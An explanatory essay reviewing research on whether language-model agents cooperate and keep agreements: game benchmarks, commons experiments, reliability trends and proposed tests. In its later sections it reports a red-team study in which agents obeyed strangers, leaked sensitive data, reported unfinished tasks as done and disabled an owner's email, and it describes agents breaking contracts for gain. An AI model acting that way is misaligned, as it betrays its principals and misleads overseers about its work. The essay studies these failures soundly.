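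Users could correct such mistakes, but only 8 of 91 revised an opinion. Some of the rest may have been satisfied, and some may never have looked. Correcting the agent's notes affects only future discussions, so users have to find and fix each earlier mistake separately.

The winning statements also tended to be vague, which fits the concern that a statement designed to please a large group may have little content. Two AI judges scored them 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. Statements from a single model that read all the opinions and had instructions to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, but the judges disagreed about how well those statements represented the agents.

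People who stay away also miss the chance to change their minds. Many theorists value deliberation because people hear reasons they had not considered, but on this site the agents exchange those reasons while the user is absent. Some users may learn something by reading the result. But with the Habermas Machine, minorities gained weight in the revised statement after members had read the first one and objected to it. People who never read a statement can't object to it, and they have less reason to feel bound by it. The site could ask users to approve each opinion before it counts, but delegation would then save less time.

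## How far the results carry outside the laboratory, and how soon

Experiments with language-model agents are good evidence of how cooperation can fail, but not of how often it would fail in ordinary use. Small changes to a game can greatly change its result, most of the models tested are older or smaller than the best available in December 2026, and few experiments include real money or people trying to cheat. Agents already seem good enough for simple deals that a person approves or a marketplace enforces. The evidence does not support any particular date for when they might be good enough for unsupervised agreements among many rival parties.

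### Twelve models compared with people

The broadest check of laboratory results against human behaviour is SILICA, which Bin Tareaf (2026) describes in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*. It consists of five types of game with published human results: a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a set of bargaining games, a game of guessing how far ahead the other player thinks, and a game in which a group must agree on a name. Bin Tareaf tested twelve openly downloadable models in 9,115 runs, starting in August 2026.

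The agents often behaved differently from people, even when they started out similarly. In public goods games, people typically contribute about half of their points in the first round and about 15% in the tenth. Eight of the eleven models with enough data came close to the human figure in the first round, but none did in the last. Seven contributed more at the end than at the start. In the prisoner's dilemma, where average human cooperation rates range from 20% to 50%, ten models cooperated at least 73% of the time and the other two at most 7%.

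Punishment also worked differently in models than in people, who usually contribute more when they can pay to punish free-riders. Among the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison, the option lowered final contributions in four and did not clearly raise them in any. Contributions tended to fall most among the models that spent the most on punishment. An institution that works for people may therefore need to be tested again on agents before anyone relies on it to govern them.

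Bin Tareaf then changed details that carry no information about the game. Listing the same two moves in the opposite order cut Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points and Llama-3.1's by 40. Only 8 of 71 comparisons of this kind showed a clear effect, compared with 56 of 111 for changes to the content of the prompt or the set-up, such as a selfish personality or a shorter memory. It is reasonable for an agent to respond to a new personality, but owners are unlikely to think of checking the order of a list, which in a few models mattered as much as the incentives.

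Bin Tareaf altered the ultimatum game to find out whether models follow payoffs or remembered experiments. One player offers the other a share of 100 points, and normally both get nothing if the second player refuses. People usually refuse offers below about a third. In the altered version, a player who refused got 40 points, so refusing any offer below 40 earned more than accepting it. Each model received the same series of offers, from 10 to 50 points.

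Refusing an offer earned a model 40 points. Only R1-Distill, a small model trained to reason, refused offers up to 37 and accepted those of 40 or more. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30, which is close to the usual human cut-off, but lost a few points each time it accepted 33 or 37. It may have been copying the behavior reported in published experiments. Qwen3-8B matched neither that behavior nor the payoffs, since it accepted every offer, even one of 10 points. An average refusal rate would hide these differences, so it would be a poor basis for predicting what a model would do in a new kind of deal.

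The naming game shows how easily a researcher can misread such results. Pairs of agents drawn from a group of 24 had to pick the same name from a list of ten. When every agent saw the names in the same order, some models agreed from the first interaction, which Bin Tareaf at first took to mean that they were recalling a convention instead of forming one. When each agent got its own order, most groups still agreed but took about 1.5 to 2.5 times as long, so some negotiation did take place.

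SILICA tested twelve models, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so it provides little evidence about how the best models behave. Its only reasoning model succeeded, which gives some reason to expect the best models to do better, since it fits earlier evidence that reasoning makes agents follow incentives more closely.

### Reliable compared with whom?

Agents need to fail as people do if they stand in for people in experiments, but not if they are used as coordination tools. Human contributions to a common pot collapse over ten rounds, so an agent that keeps contributing may be a better partner than a person, as long as it stops when others exploit it.

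People also ruin shared resources. In *Behavioural patterns behind the demise of the commons across different cultures* (Jusup, Maciel-Cardoso and colleagues, 2020), 31 groups of six people in China and Spain logged a virtual forest for up to 50 rounds, for real money and without discussion. Only two groups ended near the number of trees that gives the highest sustainable yield. Eight cut the forest too far for it to regrow, and at least six more were heading that way. Players' choices depended more on how much they had logged in earlier rounds than on how many trees were left.

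These players did not know exactly how the forest regrew. *Cooperation Is Not Enough* (Schill, Wijermans and colleagues, 2016) describes an easier test, in which groups of four knew how their resource regrew and could talk face to face whenever they liked. Nine of 19 groups agreed on how much to take and kept to it throughout. Some of those nine still took too much or too little for most of the game because they had agreed on the wrong amount.

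In Rehm's 2026 fishery, 29 of 40 groups of agents without laws of their own kept the lake's fish stock from collapsing. Their failure rate of about one in four is not obviously worse than the human rate, but the games played by agents and people differ too much to conclude that agents manage resources better. In the Risk-like game, agents also kept their agreements about as often as people did.

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews fifteen studies that compared language models with people in strategic games, and finds that the published results rarely show how large the difference was. Bin Tareaf points out that most of the human results in SILICA come from university participants in Europe, North America and Israel, and that behaviour in bargaining games varies across cultures.

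For many uses, an agent should also be compared with what would happen without it, rather than with strangers in a laboratory. A company that lets an agent negotiate with its suppliers would otherwise use a trained buyer, backed by a contract, a legal department and years of dealings with the same firms. An agent could outperform students in a fishing game and still be a bad replacement for that buyer. But even an unreliable agent might be an improvement for ten neighbours who would otherwise never organise a shared repair.

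### Working with unfamiliar partners

Outside the laboratory, agents will meet partners and situations that their developers did not foresee. A contest at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference, tested how well agents handle unfamiliar partners and situations. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Concordia is software in which a language model acts as a game master, describing a scene and deciding the outcome of each character's actions.

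The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted agents. They practised on five kinds of situation:

- friends choosing a pub
- merchants haggling over fruit
- workers deciding whether to strike
- villages forming an alliance against raiders
- contestants playing small dilemmas on a reality show

The organisers then tested the agents on 14 new scenarios with new partners. Sometimes the submitted agent controlled most of the characters, and sometimes it joined a group that already had its own habits.

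Agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible score) to 1 (the best). Only five did clearly better than the organisers' basic comparison agent. Scores were lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several participants said their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios, so they may have tuned them too closely to those scenarios. A company that tests its agent only on familiar negotiations could make the same mistake.

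Every team in the contest had to use Gemma 2 9B, a small model even in 2024, which sometimes failed to produce a sensible answer. The contest is therefore more useful as a template for future tests than as a measure of what agents can do now.

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that newer models still have some trouble coordinating with strangers. In one of their games, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which. Both gain 10 points if Bob is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall that hides the animal from Bob. The light is useful only if they already agree on what it means. If each picks a meaning at random, Bob is wrong half the time and they average 0 points, whereas removing the wall guarantees them 5.

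Many models used the light anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro turned it on to mean "cat" and GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog", each treating its own choice as the natural one. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, usually removed the wall. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 more likely to remove it, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

Hayler and colleagues largely solved this problem by telling both agents to avoid arbitrary conventions. The agents then consistently removed the wall. The same instruction made agents too cautious in games where they had time to develop a convention. Agents that can talk would not need the instruction for a puzzle this simple, but the result suggests that rival developers could prevent some failures by agreeing on a few published principles.

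Unfamiliar partners are also a problem when agents can send text. *For Your Eyes Only* (2026) tested seven models in a signalling game and found that different models coordinated less well with each other than copies of the same model did.

### How old the tested models are

By December 2026, the strongest public models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. The main experiments tested none of them. The table lists the strongest or newest models in the main experiments on each question, with a judgement of what better models might change.

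| Question | Models tested | What better models might change |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a shared resource alive | GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus in 2024; GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 since | Probably a lot, where poor planning was the cause |
| Cooperating with a long shared history | Small open models | Unknown |
| Contracts and mediators that software enforces | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 | Little, since most groups already use them well |
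| Contracts that nobody enforces | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol | Little, unless training or instructions change |
| Promises in strategy games | o3 and Kimi K2 in Diplomacy; Gemini 3.1 Pro in the Risk-like game | Unclear, because skill helps both in keeping promises and in misleading others |
| Bargaining between two parties | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 | Better terms for the stronger side, but few extra deals |
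| One agent each, or one for all | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol | Possibly a lot, since clear instructions already repair much of the gap |
| Mediating between people | The Habermas Machine, tested by 2023; GPT-5 | Clearer proposals, but no extra reason to act on them |

The age of the models matters most when the failure was a mistake. A group of agents that empties a lake because none of them worked out the sustainable catch may succeed with the next model. But a customer's agent that withholds the last payment after the food has arrived earns more by doing so, and a model that reasons better would notice the same opportunity. The catering results are therefore more relevant to agents in 2027 than the 2024 fishing results.

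Several other well-known results come from small or old models, including the growing generosity in the donor game, the disarmament in Welfare Diplomacy and Johnson's finding that agents can overload a resource more often than if they decided by coin flip.

Some problems persist even with strong models. Paliskara and colleagues chose tasks in which each user's request was well within the models' abilities, and teams running Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 still did worse than a coordinator. In their test with a software deadline, the coordinator finished corrections almost exactly in order of value, while the teams' order matched the order of value for at most half of the pairs of corrections. Both models had successors by December, but the teams struggled mainly because nobody set priorities, and greater ability does not automatically give one agent the authority to set them.

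### What the laboratory leaves out

In some respects, cooperation should be easier outside the laboratory, where courts, deposits and the prospect of losing future business discourage cheating. Agents can also stop and ask the people they act for. They would therefore probably break contracts less often in ordinary commerce than they did in experiments where contracts were not enforced.

But a protection such as a reputation system helps only if agents act on what it shows, and they do not always do so. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), agents negotiated repeatedly in groups that included a hidden adversary. They learned to tell it apart from the cooperative members, but without further guidance their results were not significantly better than those of agents that kept no record of trust.

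Other differences make real cooperation harder. Piatti and colleagues acknowledge that a real shared resource may regrow at a varying rate and have users with different interests. Real fishers can also hide part of their catch. High stakes attract more determined cheats, since someone might spend £1,000 to deceive an agent that controls a £1 million contract but not one that is selling a bicycle. Each extra party might veto a deal and adds another point where a message can get lost.

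Most games also leave out the more basic problem of knowing whom to obey. In a game, the experimenter gives the agent its instructions and the other players can only bargain with it, whereas an agent with an email account can get requests from anyone.

In February 2026, for *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, their own email accounts, lasting memory and control of a computer. Twenty AI researchers worked with the agents for two weeks, tried to make them fail, and found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents followed instructions from people who had no authority over them, revealed sensitive information and reported finishing tasks they had not finished. One agent disabled its owner's email program to protect a stranger's secret.

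Each of these failures would damage a coordination tool. A delegate that obeys the other side's instructions is useless, and a monitor that reports checks it never made is worse than no monitor. But Shapira and colleagues showed only that such failures can happen, and did not try to measure how often. They encouraged participants to make the agents fail, and they ignored the software's security advice against letting strangers contact the agents. A well-run product should do better, though it would face attackers with more time and more to gain.

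Some evidence suggests that results from games carry over to practical work. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) links how models play cooperation games to how well teams of them perform scientific tasks. But members of such a team share a goal, so the link may be weaker for agents that represent competing parties.

### How small failure rates add up

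An agreement among many agents needs each of them to be very reliable. As an illustration, suppose that each of five agents keeps a deal with probability 0.99 in each round, independently of the others. Over twelve rounds there are 60 chances for someone to break it, so the probability that nobody does is

$$0.99^{5\times 12}\approx 0.55.$$

| Chance that an agent keeps the deal in a given round | Five agents all keep it for twelve rounds | Sixteen agents all keep it for twelve rounds |
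|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 55% | 15% |
| 0.999 | 94% | 83% |

These are calculations, not experimental results, and they assume that failures are unrelated. Copies of one model may fail together. In the extreme case, where all five agents break the deal whenever one does, it survives intact 89% of the time at 0.99. But each failure is then much worse, because no agent is still keeping the deal.

A single breach also doesn't have to end an agreement. If the group notices and repairs nine out of ten breaches before they do harm, agents with a reliability of 0.99 get the results in the table's 0.999 row, so a good procedure for correcting mistakes could help as much as making the agents breach a tenth as often. The results are worse than those in the table if each breach sets off retaliation, as it did among agents with long memories.

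The range in the table is close to what agents have achieved under favourable conditions. In the catering game, agents whose prompts included a sentence discouraging breaches were the first to break the contract in 2.8% to 13.1% of eleven-week games. If the risk were the same every week, that would be a weekly reliability of about 0.987 to 0.997, but breaches were more tempting near the end.

Telling these levels apart takes many trials. An agent would have to keep its word about 300 times in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than once in a hundred rounds. It would need about 3,000 to show that it fails less than once in a thousand. Many of the experiments on shared resources ran each model only five times.

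### What the trend across models can show

Competent play has become more common between the fishery experiments of 2024 and Rehm's in 2026. But the games and the mix of models differ, so these results don't show when agents will cooperate reliably under pressure.

A better comparison gives several generations of models the same test. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) did this for individual tasks. It tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on general research tasks and airline customer service. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded instructions, made software tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were.

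Over those two years, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the research tasks. Agents often failed at a task they had completed on another attempt, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. But newer models were better at judging their own chances of success, and they broke fewer rules. In customer service, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is a serious fault in an agent that makes deals.

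Two sets of tasks are too few to establish a general law, and neither tested whether agents keep agreements. Developers may also improve consistency quickly once they aim for it. Still, the results give reason not to assume that models will become dependable as fast as they become capable.

### Why skill, disposition and trust may advance at different speeds

Skills such as planning a sustainable catch, finding a good price and understanding a contract tend to improve with general ability, which rose very quickly in 2026. Many of the remaining planning failures could therefore disappear within a few model releases.

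An agent's disposition is what it does when it could gain by cheating. Developers can make an agent more or less cooperative in a single release, as the opposite trends in OpenAI's and Google's models suggest, and its owner can change its disposition again with one sentence in a prompt. There is therefore no steady trend from which to forecast, and progress depends on what companies choose to train and what customers and courts demand.

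People need to see a record of results before they trust an agent. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) argues that people tend to stop delegating after an agent lets them down once. A shop whose agent makes a thousand small purchases a week can soon see whether it is reliable. Someone who signs one important contract a year would need a decade to see ten outcomes, and the supplier might replace the model many times before then. People will therefore probably trust agents first with deals that are small, frequent and easy to check.

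These differences suggest the order in which uses will become practical more clearly than the dates. AI facilitators, which Forethought also ranks as the most achievable tool, are usable now, and so are agents that make small purchases with a person's approval. Agents that commit their principals to routine deals without asking could become common within a few years, if marketplaces hold deposits and settle disputes. Dependable agreements among dozens of rivals who can hide what they do might be two years away or more than ten. These are all judgements, and the last range is wide because hardly anyone has tested such agreements.

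### Experiments that would narrow the range

Researchers first need a fixed set of games to run on every major model release, with the same partners, several wordings and hundreds of runs. Part of the set should stay secret, as in the Concordia contest, so that developers cannot train for it. Groups of people should play under the same rules. If agents' failure rates fell about tenfold between generations, the shorter estimates would become much more plausible. If skill scores rose but agents still broke as many agreements, better models alone would not be enough.

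Researchers also need to test groups that include both people and agents. Piatti and colleagues suggest studying whether norms that develop in mixed communities work better or worse than those agents develop alone. The same trials could include people paid to cheat and vary the number of parties. If failures rose steeply as groups grew, that would support the longer time estimates, even if two-party deals went perfectly.

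To study trust, researchers could give several hundred households or small firms an agent for a year, cover any losses, and record what people delegate before and after the agent's first serious mistake. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* recommends realistic conditions, such as several people in one conversation and a user who is busy but reachable, and judging success by what happened instead of by the agent's account. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* often reported work they had not done, so a trial that relied on such accounts could make agents look ready years too early.
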